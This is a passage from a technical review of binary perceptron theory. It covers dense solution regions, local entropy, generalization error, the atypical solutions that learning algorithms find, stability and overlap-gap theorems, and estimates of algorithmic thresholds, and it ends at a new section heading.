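High-margin solutions are also closer to each other than typical solutions are, but they don't form a dense region on their own. By Gong and Li's theorem, strong freezing holds at every margin, so a typical solution with margin 0.2 has no other solution with margin 0.2 nearby. Its close neighbours have smaller margins. Baldassi and colleagues therefore describe a dense region as many high-margin solutions, isolated from one another but connected through solutions of lower margin.

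On ten problems with 2,001 weights, an algorithm designed to seek out the densest regions found solutions with only slightly higher local entropy than the theory predicts for maximum-margin solutions. Maximum-margin solutions therefore lie in regions that are nearly, but not quite, the densest.

### Proofs of large clusters

Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, tried to prove that dense regions exist by looking for groups of solutions that are all close to each other. Two settings chosen at random at distance rN from the same centre differ in about 2r(1 − r)N weights, so a dense region must contain groups of any chosen size whose members all lie at about this distance from one another. The researchers proved, rigorously apart from one numerical optimization, that at low constraint density there are exponentially many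 pairs of solutions at any distance proportional to N, however small the proportion. Close pairs are far from sufficient for a dense region, but for larger groups the researchers had to rely on the replica method to argue that the groups exist.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved a much stronger result about connectivity. They call two solutions adjacent if they differ in one weight, and define a cluster as a maximal set of solutions connected by such steps. In the symmetric model at low enough density, there is with high probability a cluster of diameter N. This cluster contains two solutions that differ in every weight, and flipping one weight at a time can turn one into the other without violating a constraint. In the asymmetric model, also at low enough density, they proved that for every ε > 0 there is a cluster of diameter at least (1 − ε)N.

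Abbe and colleagues' proof builds the cluster from the outputs of an algorithm that sets most of the weights arbitrarily and uses the rest to repair the constraints, working in rounds on the patterns in the worst condition. The proof flips the arbitrary weights one at a time, reruns the algorithm after each flip, and fills in the steps between successive outputs with further solutions. At low density the repairs need only a small fraction of the weights, so the walk can reverse nearly all the weights. The densities are very low, with a density constant of 1/10,000 used for the asymmetric model at zero margin.

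This cluster contains an exponentially small share of all solutions. Abbe and colleagues could conclude this for the symmetric model and expected it for the asymmetric one, for which Gong and Li have since proved the missing step. Every member of a cluster with diameter proportional to N is far from some other member. Each step of the walk between them increases the distance from the starting point by at most one, so the walk passes through solutions at every intermediate distance. Each member therefore has other solutions at small distances proportional to N, and strong freezing makes solutions with such neighbors exponentially rare.

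However, a large connected cluster need not be dense. Abbe and colleagues picture theirs as a wide but thin web, and their theorem gives no lower bound on how many solutions surround each point. It proves a large part of the physicists' claim, that rare, extensive, connected structures exist, but it does not prove that the local entropy at the core is near-maximal.

They also proved that large clusters exist at higher densities, around solutions with a margin. In both models, almost all solutions that satisfy slightly stricter constraints lie in clusters whose diameter is a positive fraction of N. In the symmetric model, one can tighten the constraints a little at any density below capacity and still have solutions, so such clusters exist at every density below capacity. The same conclusion for the asymmetric model requires assuming that a sharp capacity exists at each margin and doesn't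 drop abruptly as the margin increases.

### The error of one draw and of the average

In the teacher–student problem, we can ask whether solutions in dense regions also generalize well. We first take a student drawn at random from the posterior. The overlap between its weights w and the teacher's weights T is R = w·T/N, which is 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if half of them do.

Whether the two perceptrons classify a new Gaussian pattern alike depends only on the part of the pattern that lies in the plane containing w and T. In that plane, all directions are equally likely. The student's output changes sign across the line perpendicular to w, and the teacher's changes sign across the line perpendicular to T. These lines cross at the angle θ = arccos(R), so the outputs disagree in two opposite wedges of angle θ. The wedges fill 2θ out of the full 2π, and the error is

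θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

The solutions can also vote on the label of the new pattern x. The majority label is the more probable one given the data, so no other rule can have a lower average error. The posterior average of the weights, m, has entries m_i between −1 and 1. The projections of the individual solutions on x are spread symmetrically around the projection of m, so the majority label is the sign of m·x. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) uses the same shortcut for noiseless labels in a more general model, computing the best label directly from the best estimate of the weights.

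To find the error of this vote, we need the angle between m and T. The overlap of T with a posterior draw is R, so averaging over draws gives m·T = NR. The squared length of m is the average of w·w′ over two independent draws w and w′, or N times their typical overlap q. But the teacher is itself distributed like a posterior draw, so two students overlap as much as a student and the teacher do, and q = R. Since the squared length of T is N, the cosine of the angle is

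NR / (√(NR) × √N) = √R,

and the error of the posterior average is arccos(√R)/π.

For R = 0.7, a single draw misclassifies a fraction arccos(0.7)/π ≈ 0.25 of new patterns, and the average of many draws misclassifies arccos(0.837)/π ≈ 0.18. The single draw makes over a third more mistakes even though it fits all the training data and comes from the correct posterior. Each draw contains random variation that the data do not determine, which averaging removes.

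*Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* calls the perceptron with weights m the "central-point network" and also finds that it generalizes as well as the Bayesian vote when the student's noise level matches the teacher's. If the noise levels don't match, q and R can differ, and the same geometry gives a cosine of R/√q. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) reports that the Bayesian error is lower than a single student's at every temperature and density.

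### Where dense-region solutions fall

The posterior average has fractional weights, so it isn't a binary perceptron. A fairer comparison for a single solution is the average with each weight rounded to +1 or −1. Given the data, the expected overlap of any binary setting v with the teacher is v·m/N, and the rounded average makes this as large as possible. It need not be a solution, but its error is a floor for every binary setting that one could choose from the data, including the members of dense regions. The replica equations for the teacher–student problem give these values:

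| | α = 0.5 | Close to α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher overlap R of a posterior draw | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Error of a posterior draw | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Error of the rounded average | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Error of the posterior average | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Near α = 1.25 the teacher becomes the only solution, so learning becomes perfect. Below that value, a solution drawn from the posterior has an overlap of at most about 0.7 with the teacher.

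To measure how well dense-region solutions generalize, Baldassi and colleagues (2015) computed the error of the reference solution with the highest local entropy at d = 0.025. In their curves, its error is clearly below that of a typical solution (a posterior draw) and above that of the posterior average up to α ≈ 1.2, where the corresponding solution of their equations disappears. At α = 0.5, the floor in the table therefore puts the reference solution's error between 0.34 and 0.41. When they chose the reference for its local entropy at a larger d, its error fell further towards that of the posterior average.

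This ordering follows from the position of the centre. The expected overlap of a setting v with the teacher is v·m/N, so a setting generalizes better the more closely it aligns with m. A typical solution is one random member of a widely spread set, so its overlap with m is only R. A setting in the middle of the set is closer to most of the other solutions, and the teacher is likely to be one of those.

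A solution in a dense region isn't necessarily near m, because the region contains an exponentially small share of the posterior and hardly affects the average. In the perceptron, however, margins connect density with closeness to m. The projection of m on a training pattern is the average of the projections of all solutions, each of which is on the correct side. A typical solution has some patterns very near the boundary, but these patterns differ between solutions, so averaging removes these small margins. The centre m therefore satisfies the constraints with large margins. A binary weight vector that points in nearly the same direction can do so too, and large margins in turn produce dense surroundings.

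The dependence on d fits this explanation. At d = 0.025, the measure counts only solutions very close to the reference, which are atypical and almost certainly don't include the teacher. As d increases, the count includes more typical solutions. Eventually the local entropy equals the entropy of the whole solution set, so the measure favors a reference close to typical solutions, including the teacher. The reference's error then stops falling. The best reference at that distance should be close to the rounded average, subject to fitting all the training data.

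Baldassi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network with several layers of binary weights, which they trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Starting from the solution their training algorithm found, they took a random walk through other weight settings that also classified every training image correctly. As the walk moved away from its starting point, the density of solutions around it fell and the error on new images rose.

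## Which solutions learning algorithms return

Simulated annealing, a standard search method from physics, fails on large binary perceptrons. It proposes flipping one weight at a time and accepts or rejects each flip according to the change in the number of violated patterns, while slowly lowering the temperature. The acceptance rule obeys detailed balance, so in equilibrium every flip happens as often as its reverse. Given a long enough run, the weights would therefore follow the Gibbs measure and end at a typical solution. But Baldassi and colleagues found in 2015 that annealing often got stuck in local minima, even at low constraint density and with extremely slow cooling. The time it needed grew exponentially with N.

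A random walk that visits only solutions can't sample them either. El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) point out in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* that the solutions are not connected, so the walk cannot get from one isolated solution to another by flipping one weight at a time.

Yet four much simpler heuristics find solutions for random labels at densities up to about 0.7, in time that grows almost linearly with input size. None of them samples from the Gibbs measure, so they need not end at a typical solution.

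### How the successful rules work

Belief propagation estimates, for each weight, the share of solutions in which that weight is +1. For random patterns below capacity, physicists believe that these estimates become exact as N grows. Reinforced belief propagation uses them to search for a single solution. It adds a bias to each weight towards the value that is more likely under the current estimate, then recalculates the estimates. The biases accumulate over many repetitions until each weight has settled on +1 or −1. The resulting solution is atypical, even though the estimates describe typical solutions. A likely reason is that the biases first pull the weights towards the average of all solutions, which satisfies the constraints with large margins.

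SBPI, short for "stochastic belief-propagation-inspired", is a crude simplification of this method. It processes one pattern at a time, and each weight has a small number of hidden states that determine its sign. The rule changes these states after an error and when a correct output is close to the threshold. The updates after correct outputs favour solutions with some margin.

The multistage majority algorithm, which Kim and Roche introduced in 1998, is easier to analyse. Abbe and colleagues used a version of it in their proof that wide clusters exist. For zero margin and pattern entries of ±1, multiply each pattern by its label, so that every projection must end up positive. Then set the weights in blocks:

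1. Choose most of the weights arbitrarily. About half of the partial projections are now negative.
2. For each weight in the next block, look at the corresponding entry in every pattern and choose the majority sign. This raises most of the projections.
3. Pick out the patterns with the lowest partial projections, and let only these vote on the next block.
4. Repeat with fewer and fewer patterns until all the weights are set.

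When m patterns vote, each new weight raises the projection of each voting pattern by about √(2/(πm)) on average. Raising them all by 2√N therefore takes about √(2πmN) weights. Later rounds involve fewer patterns, so they need fewer weights. Here is an invented example with 10,000 weights and 51 patterns:

| Step | Weights set | Patterns voting | Average gain per voting pattern | Projections still negative |
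|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice | 8,000 | None | – | About 25 |
| First vote | 1,500 | All 51 | 168 | About 2 |
| Second vote | 500 | The lowest 5 | 188 | Usually none |

The second vote moves the other 46 projections up or down by only about 22, which rarely makes one of them negative. It also lifts the lowest five well past zero, whereas a typical solution leaves some patterns right at the boundary.

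Abbe and colleagues proved that, at low enough density, their algorithm finds a solution with high probability in time of order N². This solution lies in the wide cluster, so it is atypical.

### The surroundings of returned solutions

The heuristics work at much higher densities than this proof covers, but the evidence there is experimental. Baldassi and colleagues ran SBPI on random labels at α = 0.4 and estimated the local entropy around the solutions it returned. For N = 1,001, they used random walks that flipped one weight at a time and stayed within the set of solutions. For N = 10,001, they used belief propagation to count solutions at each distance.

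Both estimates were positive at small distances, where the theory for a typical solution predicts no solutions. The belief-propagation curve lay somewhat below the theoretical curve for the densest regions, as expected, because the theory uses the best reference for each distance while the experiment uses the same reference for all distances. The random walks gave lower values because they include only solutions that single flips can reach.

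The walks travelled a distance proportional to N from their starting points. They could hardly have started from a typical solution. In the teacher–student problem of the same size and density, the one-flip calculation gives an average of only about 0.04 neighbouring solutions for the teacher.

In a second experiment, on the teacher–student problem with α = 0.5 and N = 1,001, Baldassi and colleagues applied belief propagation to a solution from SBPI and, as a control, to the teacher, which is a typical solution. The estimate matched the theory for isolated solutions around the teacher but not around the SBPI solution. Because the method can detect isolation, the dense surroundings are unlikely to be an artefact of belief propagation.

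The returned solutions also generalized better than typical ones. Across 100 samples at each density, with N = 10,001, the error of SBPI solutions closely followed the theoretical error of the solution with the highest local entropy at d = 0.025. SBPI does not compute local entropy, so this agreement was not built into the algorithm.

A solution can be surrounded by many others without being connected to them by single flips. Barbier (2024), in *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, considered planted solutions with any distribution of margins. If the density of margins is positive at the boundary, the counting argument for typical solutions still applies, and the solution is isolated at the shortest distances even if there are exponentially many others further out. For a solution to have neighbours at every distance, including the shortest, the density of its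 margins must fall to zero at the boundary.

Barbier therefore studied chains in which each solution differs from the last by a few flips, and compared the theory with Monte Carlo runs that started from a planted solution. In the simplest chains, each solution depends only on the one before. At α = 0.5, these chains can move arbitrarily far from the start only if κ exceeds about √(0.91 ln N), which is 2.9 for 10,000 weights. Below that value, the simulations still found connected solutions far from the start, but each solution also depended on ones earlier in the chain.

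### Searching for dense regions directly

If density makes solutions accessible, a search that favors dense regions should succeed where annealing fails. Baldassi and colleagues tested this with entropy-driven Monte Carlo. It proposes weight flips and accepts or rejects them by the same kind of rule as annealing, but its energy is minus the local entropy, which belief propagation estimates at each step.

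At α = 0.3, with N between 201 and 1,601 and 100 random problems, the number of steps grew only as about N^1.2. The method avoided local minima even when it rejected every flip that lowered the local entropy. It also worked on random 4-SAT in a range where annealing fails. Annealing gets stuck because it uses the number of errors as its energy. Detailed balance alone cannot explain the failure, since this method's acceptance rule obeys it too.

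Estimating the local entropy at every step takes a lot of computation. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) replaces the estimate with several copies of the network, all trained on the same data, and adds an energy term that attracts the copies to one another. Near an isolated solution, all the copies can fit the data only if they coincide. In a dense region, they can occupy different solutions and still stay close together, so there are many more low-energy arrangements. The paper applies this idea to annealing, gradient descent and belief propagation, in discrete networks with one or two layers. One of the resulting algorithms closely resembles a procedure already in use for training deep networks.

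*Entropy-SGD* (2016) brings the same idea to deep networks with continuous weights. It replaces the training loss f(w) with minus a smoothed local entropy,

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−f(w′) − (γ/2)|w − w′|²) dw′.

The integral is large when many settings near w have low loss, and γ controls how near they must be. The gradient of F is γ(⟨w′⟩ − w), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ under the distribution inside the integral. An inner loop of noisy gradient steps estimates this average, and an outer loop moves w towards it.

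These methods show that looking for dense regions is enough to make the search easy. SBPI and the majority algorithm don't estimate density, so they may succeed for a different reason.

### Stable algorithms cannot sample typical solutions

A proof by El Alaoui and Gamarnik limits which other efficient algorithms could return typical solutions. In the symmetric model, at every density below capacity, the output of a stable algorithm cannot be close to a uniform draw from the solutions. An algorithm is stable if a small random change to the patterns changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights it returns.

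The reason is that the solutions themselves are unstable. In the earlier example with 10,000 weights, 5,000 Gaussian patterns and κ = 1, replacing each pattern with a new one whose correlation with the old is 0.995 shifts each projection by about 10. A typical solution has many patterns closer to the boundary than that, and the chance that it still satisfies all 5,000 constraints is about 10^(−62). The counting argument that proves isolation also applies to the settings close to it, so they almost certainly don't solve the new problem either.

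If a stable algorithm produced nearly uniform samples for both sets of patterns, its outputs would barely differ between the two. Moving solutions only a short distance would then turn one uniform measure into the other. But nearly every solution would have to move a distance proportional to N, which is a contradiction.

El Alaoui and Gamarnik also ruled out sampling by some shallow Boolean circuits. They believe that no algorithm can sample these solutions in polynomial time at any positive density, but proving this would separate two major complexity classes and is far out of reach. Their paper also leaves open whether simulated annealing needs exponential time to sample.

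The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that always returns isolated solutions. Such an algorithm might select only isolated solutions with some special feature, which would make its output far from uniform.

### Why they cannot reliably find an isolated one

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this possibility for the asymmetric model with Gaussian patterns in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*. At every density and margin, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842 in the limit of large N. "Isolated" here means that no other solution lies within ιN flips, for any fixed fraction ι. The bound holds even if the output only has to be close to such a solution, so adding a final clean-up step does not avoid it.

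The proof compares the original data with a slightly changed copy. In an isolated solution, any single flip breaks some constraint, so at least one pattern is very close to the boundary. The change to the data is small, but large enough to push this pattern across the boundary about half the time. The old solution therefore solves the new problem with probability at most about 1/2. Each nearby setting also solves the new problem with probability at most about 1/2. It did not solve the old problem, so it has at least one pattern on the wrong side, and the change moves that pattern to the right side at most about half the time.

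Suppose now that the algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability s. Because the algorithm is stable, its outputs for the old and new data are close. So for suitable old data, a small ball around the old output contains an isolated solution of the new problem with probability of about s or more. Since that solution is isolated, it is the only one in the ball.

It is hard to arrange for a ball to contain exactly one solution so reliably. No single setting accounts for more than about half of the probability, so one can divide the ball into two parts that each contain the only solution with probability at least s/3. Any two settings in the ball agree on most of their weights, and a change that helps one to satisfy a constraint tends to help the other. By a correlation inequality due to Loren Pitt, a solution in one part therefore cannot make a solution in the other part less likely.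 Both parts contain a solution with probability at least

(s/3) × (2s/3) = 2s²/9.

But then the ball contains at least two solutions, which can happen with probability at most 1 − s. So 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, which gives s ≤ 0.842.

This bound is probably far from the true value. Gong and colleagues expect the number of new solutions in the ball to behave roughly like a Poisson variable, which equals one with probability at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Even this heuristic wouldn't show that the probability goes to zero, so a stronger theorem will need a different idea.

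A stronger result holds for stable algorithms that almost always succeed. If a stable algorithm has probability δ of failing to find a solution, its probability of finding an isolated one goes to zero as δ does. The proof again divides the ball into parts, but uses the probability that each part contains no solutions. These events also cannot make each other less likely, so if the algorithm often found isolated solutions, the ball would sometimes contain no solutions at all. This cannot happen if a stable algorithm nearly always has a solution near its output. The explicit bound is weak, because guaranteeing that fewer than 10% of outputs are isolated requires δ below about 6 × 10^(−12). However, if the algorithm's failure probability vanishes as N grows, so does its probability of returning an isolated solution.

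Gong and Li combined this theorem with strong freezing to show that a stable algorithm that succeeds with high probability almost always returns one of the rare solutions that are not isolated. In the asymmetric model with Gaussian patterns, this holds at every density and margin where such an algorithm exists.

The conclusion is weaker than the physicists' claim about dense regions, because a solution counts as an exception if it has even one neighbour. The theorems establish that the returned solutions are atypical, but only the experiments indicate how many other solutions lie near them.

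### Which algorithms the theorems cover

*Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) proves that the Kim–Roche majority algorithm is stable. Because the algorithm also succeeds with high probability at low density, Gong and colleagues concluded that it avoids isolated solutions. They also showed that an algorithm is stable if its outputs are polynomials in the pattern entries, with degree well below N/ln N. According to a widely used conjecture, the failure of such polynomials to find isolated solutions suggests that reliably finding one takes time nearly exponential in N, which is not much better than random guessing.

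They expect Abbe and colleagues' algorithm and several related ones to be stable too, but have not proved it. The theorem also assumes independent random patterns with independent labels, so it does not directly cover labels generated by a teacher. The evidence that SBPI finds atypical solutions to the teacher–student problem comes only from the experiments.

The symmetric model causes a further difficulty because a change that helps one setting satisfy a two-sided constraint may push another past the opposite edge. Gong and colleagues avoid this by considering only balls so small that each pattern can reach at most one edge. Their result for this model therefore covers isolation only up to about √N/(ln N)² flips, or one flip when N = 10,000.

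*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) removes some of these restrictions for a different class of algorithms. An online algorithm here fixes the weights one at a time, using only the pattern entries for the weights considered so far, and never revises a choice. SBPI is online in the other common sense, because it receives the patterns one at a time. The paper proves that every online algorithm has a vanishing probability of finding an isolated solution, at every density and margin, in both the symmetric and the asymmetric model. The proof does not require the algorithm to be stable, which is useful because nobody knows whether one recent online algorithm is.

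Long runs of SGD do not clearly belong to either class. SGD revises its weights many times, so it is not online in this sense. El Alaoui and Gamarnik note that iterative algorithms built from sufficiently smooth operations are stable when they run for a constant number of steps, but the bound on their sensitivity usually depends on the number of steps. If each step could enlarge a difference by 1%, then 1,000 steps could enlarge it by a factor of about 21,000. The actual growth may be much smaller, but proving that would require analyzing the training process.

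Weights of ±1 add another complication because a gradient step cannot change +1 gradually into −1. Training therefore usually adjusts a continuous surrogate for each weight, a hidden real number whose sign the network uses as the weight. A tiny change in the data can then flip every weight whose hidden number is close to zero. A proof that such training is stable would have to show that only a vanishing fraction of the hidden numbers end up that close.

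## Up to what constraint density solutions can be found

Binary perceptrons have solutions at every constraint density below capacity, but *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes that in both models the best known efficient algorithms stop working at lower densities. In the symmetric model at κ = 1, for example, a network with 10,000 weights and 17,500 patterns typically has about 10^109 solutions, yet no stable algorithm can reliably find one.

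### Proofs and simulations in the asymmetric model

Krauth and Mézard predicted a capacity of about 0.83308 for the asymmetric model at zero margin. Ding and Sun proved that solutions exist below this value, and Brice Huang proved that none exist above it, but both proofs assumed certain numerical inequalities. Shmalo's computer-assisted proof in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verifies those that were still unverified, using interval arithmetic to rigorously bound every rounding error.

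Algorithms have been proven to find solutions only at much lower densities. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, report that the Kim–Roche majority algorithm provably works below α = 0.005, and an algorithm by Li, Schramm and Zhou up to 0.1. Jo and Lee raise the record to 0.32747 with an algorithm that sets the weights one at a time.

In simulations, heuristics do far better. *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) puts the limit of the best ones at a constraint density of 0.75 to 0.77. According to local-entropy calculations, dense regions break up in a range just above this.

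| Density α | Patterns for 10,000 weights | What changes there | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | Guarantee for the Kim–Roche algorithm ends | Proof |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | Guarantee for the Li–Schramm–Zhou algorithm ends | Proof |
| 0.32747 | 3,275 | Guarantee for Jo and Lee's algorithm ends | Proof |
| 0.36664 | 3,666 | No algorithm that sets weights one at a time works above this | Proof |
| 0.75–0.77 | 7,500–7,700 | Best heuristics stop finding solutions | Simulation |
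| 0.77–0.78 | 7,700–7,800 | Dense regions break up | Approximate calculation |
| 0.83308 | 8,331 | Solutions disappear | Proof |

The heuristics may fail because the dense regions break up, since the two happen over matching ranges of constraint density. This is weak evidence, because the range for the heuristics comes from networks of limited size and the range for the dense regions comes from approximations to the local entropy.

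Stojnic reaches a similar value by a different method. A hierarchy of increasingly detailed formulas gives the capacity, 0.8331, at its second level. At higher levels, the equations' solution has certain parameters in an order that the theory normally forbids, and the estimate falls to 0.7764 by the fifth level. Stojnic proposes that the limit of this sequence is the density at which efficient algorithms fail. No proof yet links the forbidden order to the behavior of any algorithm.

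### The limit for setting one weight at a time

Jo and Lee's algorithm is online, so it fixes each weight before seeing the pattern entries for later weights. If we again multiply each pattern by its label, a solution must make every projection positive. Setting a weight to +1 adds the corresponding entry of each pattern to that pattern's projection, and setting it to −1 subtracts that entry. If we chose the signs by coin flip, each projection would follow a random walk, and half would end up negative.

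Choosing the signs of the weights to suit the patterns raises the projections on average, but only by a limited amount. For Gaussian patterns, the squares of the average changes that one weight makes to the M projections add up to at most 2/π, whatever rule the algorithm follows. The algorithm can divide this total among the patterns in any way, but it cannot carry any unused part over to later weights.

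Suppose a majority vote over all patterns sets each weight, so that every pattern has equal influence. At α = 0.32, this raises the average projection to 1.41√N. The standard deviation around that average is still about √N, so around 8% of the projections are negative. With 10,000 weights, this violates about 250 of the 3,200 constraints.

A better rule gives more of the budget to patterns that have fallen behind, much as the later rounds of the Kim–Roche algorithm do. Jo and Lee also reserve a short final block of weights, in which each pattern that is still short gets a push proportional to its shortfall. For large N, the projection of a typical pattern then behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with an added push u_t at time t. Let E* be the smallest bound on the mean square of u_t, at all times, that still lets every path end at or above κ. The exact online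 threshold is

α = 2/(πE*).

At zero margin, computer-assisted bounds place E* between 1.736 and 1.944, which gives the values 0.367 and 0.327 in the table. Above the threshold, more computing time does not help an online algorithm, because it must fix each weight before it receives the rest of the data. SBPI and the other heuristics revise their weights, so this limit does not apply to them.

At every density below 0.32747, an efficient online algorithm finds a solution with high probability. Online algorithms almost never return isolated solutions, so the solutions it finds are atypical. This is a proved example of the mismatch between equilibrium solutions and those that algorithms find.

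The gap between the online threshold and capacity depends on the margin κ. For large positive κ, both are close to 2/(πκ²). For very negative κ, where the constraints tolerate large errors, capacity is larger than the online threshold by a factor of order κ².

*Exact Universality of Online Discrepancy* (Jo and Lee, 2026) solves the corresponding problem for the symmetric model, in which every path must end between −κ and κ. The threshold is the same for Gaussian and ±1 entries. At κ = 1, the paper's bounds imply that the threshold is below 0.85, less than half the capacity. The gap is much larger for small κ. At κ = 0.01, solutions exist once there are about 7 weights per pattern, but a bound in *Online Discrepancy for Sub-Exponential Product Distributions via Regularization* (2026) implies that online algorithms almost certainly fail with fewer than 2,500 weights per pattern.

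### Why having neighbours is not enough

An algorithm that moves between solutions by small changes needs each solution to have another close by. Local entropy counts the solutions around a reference, but Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, points out that these solutions can be isolated from one another. In the earlier example of a reference with the largest possible margin, only a fraction 10^(−43) of the settings 100 flips away are solutions, so many of these could have no other solution within a few flips. A region could therefore contain many solutions that the algorithm cannot move between.

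Barbier therefore counts paths instead of neighbours. A path is a sequence of solutions w₀, w₁, w₂, … in which each step changes an equally small fraction of the weights. In this "connected ensemble", w₀ counts for more if it has solutions nearby, those solutions count for more if they have further solutions near them, and so on to the end of the path. The steps then shrink towards zero while their number grows, so that the path can still lead to a solution unrelated to the first.

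Barbier's earlier work builds chains by choosing each solution at random from those near the last. These chains can travel far only if κ grows with N, because a randomly chosen solution is likely to be a dead end. Counting complete paths instead favours solutions from which the path can continue.

The 2025 calculation assumed "no-memory" paths, along which each solution depends on earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. At κ = 1, these paths remain stable up to α ≈ 0.74. Barbier also designed a Monte Carlo search that targets the distribution of margins at the ends of such paths. It found solutions up to about the predicted limit.

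*When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) allows more general correlations along the path. Its numerical calculation used paths of about 140,000 solutions, with consecutive solutions differing in 0.025% of their weights. As α rises, solutions far apart on the path become more strongly correlated, and the correlation length diverges at a critical density. Beyond that density, the equations have no solution that describes a long path.

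These critical densities are far below the capacity of the symmetric model, which is ln 2/ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a setting satisfies a given constraint.

| κ | Capacity | Long paths end | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 54% |
| 1.25 | 2.92 | 1.33 | 46% |

Solutions on these paths have few projections near the edges of the allowed interval. Those in the middle of a path have even fewer than those at its ends, because the path has to continue in both directions. Barbier compares the path criterion with an older one, which requires only that solutions exist at every distance from the most robust solution. The two criteria nearly agree when α and κ are small, but at larger values the older one predicts that training stays easy up to a higher density.

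### When typical solutions are connected

Even typical solutions become connected if the number of patterns grows slowly enough compared with the number of weights. At κ = 1, the earlier one-flip estimate implies that about N exp(−0.57α√N) of the possible flips lead to another solution. This number exceeds one when α is below roughly

1.8 ln N/√N,

which is 0.16 for 10,000 weights and 0.024 for a million.

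Barbier gives the same scaling of α, ln N/√N, for the regime where all solutions are connected with high probability and ordinary Monte Carlo can find them. This is compatible with strong freezing, which concerns fixed α as N grows. If α stays fixed and κ grows like √(ln N), typical solutions also become connected, because very few projections lie near the edges.

### Overlap gaps

Researchers often use the overlap gap property to prove that a whole class of algorithms fails. The property holds when no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range, so any two are either very close together or clearly apart.

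Take the example from the start of this section, with κ = 1 and α = 1.75. The expected number of pairs of solutions that differ in a fraction d of their weights is

2^N × (N choose dN) × q^M,

where q is the probability that a random pattern admits both. For d between about 0.2% and 8%, this number is exponentially small. With high probability, then, no two solutions differ by an amount in that range.

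Suppose that a stable algorithm solves this problem reliably, and that we change the patterns in many small steps until they are unrelated to the original ones, running the algorithm after each step. It is even harder for two settings to solve two different data sets than to solve the same one, so the original output and each new output still cannot differ by an amount in the gap, between 0.2% and 8% of the weights. Once the patterns are unrelated, the same kind of count shows that the two outputs must differ in at least a third of their weights. But a stable algorithm's output moves too little at each step to jump across the gap, so the algorithm must have failed at some step.

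Stojnic (2026) reports in *Ultrametric OGP* that existing bounds place the start of this gap at a density of at most 1.71 for pairs of solutions and 1.667 for triples of equally distant solutions. Larger groups of equally distant solutions eventually give looser bounds. Stojnic gets lower bounds from groups arranged like a family tree, in which siblings are closer than cousins. One level of such grouping gives a bound of 1.658, and two levels give 1.622.

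A branching overlap gap extends the overlap gap argument to trees of data sets. Two data sets on the tree share the same randomness until their branches split, and a stable algorithm's outputs form a corresponding tree of solutions. If no such tree exists, the algorithm cannot succeed. If such trees exist, an algorithm can follow a path from the root to one leaf by building its output in small increments. The proof of failure and the algorithm can therefore give exactly the same threshold.

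*Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines, for a given α, every distribution of the projections over the patterns that a Lipschitz algorithm can produce when the patterns are Gaussian. An algorithm is Lipschitz here if changing the data changes the output by at most a constant times as much, where the constant doesn't depend on N. The class includes many gradient-based and message-passing methods. As in the online problem, the answer comes from controlling a random path with a limited budget.

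Their result also gives the best average score that a Lipschitz algorithm can reach, if each pattern's score is a bounded continuous function of its projection. This differs from satisfying every constraint because the output only has to be close to a setting with weights of ±1, and the distribution of projections only has to be close to the target. With 5,000 patterns, an error of 0.1% could leave five constraints violated, while a solution must satisfy all of them. Huang and colleagues treat exact satisfaction in a companion paper, and say that, by a rounding argument, the difference does not change the thresholds.

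For the asymmetric model, their algorithm should work at higher densities than Jo and Lee's. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* notes that confirming this requires further work, including solving the control problem numerically.

Even when a proof uses an overlap gap to rule out one class of algorithms, algorithms outside that class may still find solutions. Stojnic cites the shortest-path problem as a counterexample to the claim that an overlap gap always makes a problem hard.

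### Where the estimates disagree

At κ = 1 in the symmetric model, the various criteria give very different densities:

| Density α | What changes there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | No-memory paths become unstable | Approximate calculation and simulation |
| Below 0.85 | Online algorithms stop working | Proof |
| 0.98 | Long paths of solutions end | Approximate calculation |
| 1.58 | Dense regions break up | Replica calculation |
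| 1.59–1.60 | Predicted limit for efficient algorithms | Extrapolated calculation |
| At most 1.62 | An overlap gap opens for tree-like groups | Bound evaluated numerically |
| 1.82 | Solutions disappear | Proof |

Online algorithms work under a severe restriction, so their low threshold is consistent with the other results. Those results disagree about densities between 0.98 and about 1.6. Barbier classifies training as hard there because no long paths remain. But Stojnic (2026), in *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron*, predicts that efficient algorithms work up to 1.59 or 1.60, and reports one that comes close to this in practice. If that algorithm keeps working in reasonable time as N grows, 0.98 is not a general limit for algorithms. Simulations alone cannot establish that it does, because a running time that looks manageable at moderate N may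 still grow exponentially.

Connected regions of solutions exist above a constraint density of 0.98, where Barbier's paths end, because the wide clusters that Abbe and colleagues found around solutions with a margin exist at every density below capacity. The two results can both be correct because Barbier's paths reach solutions unrelated to their starting point, and the theorem of Abbe and colleagues doesn't require clusters to do so.

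Barbier also gives every path equal weight and leaves open whether a different weighting would reveal other connected regions. The most numerous paths could disappear at 0.98 while rarer ones survive and remain accessible to algorithms.

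## Continuous weights and overparameterized shallow networks

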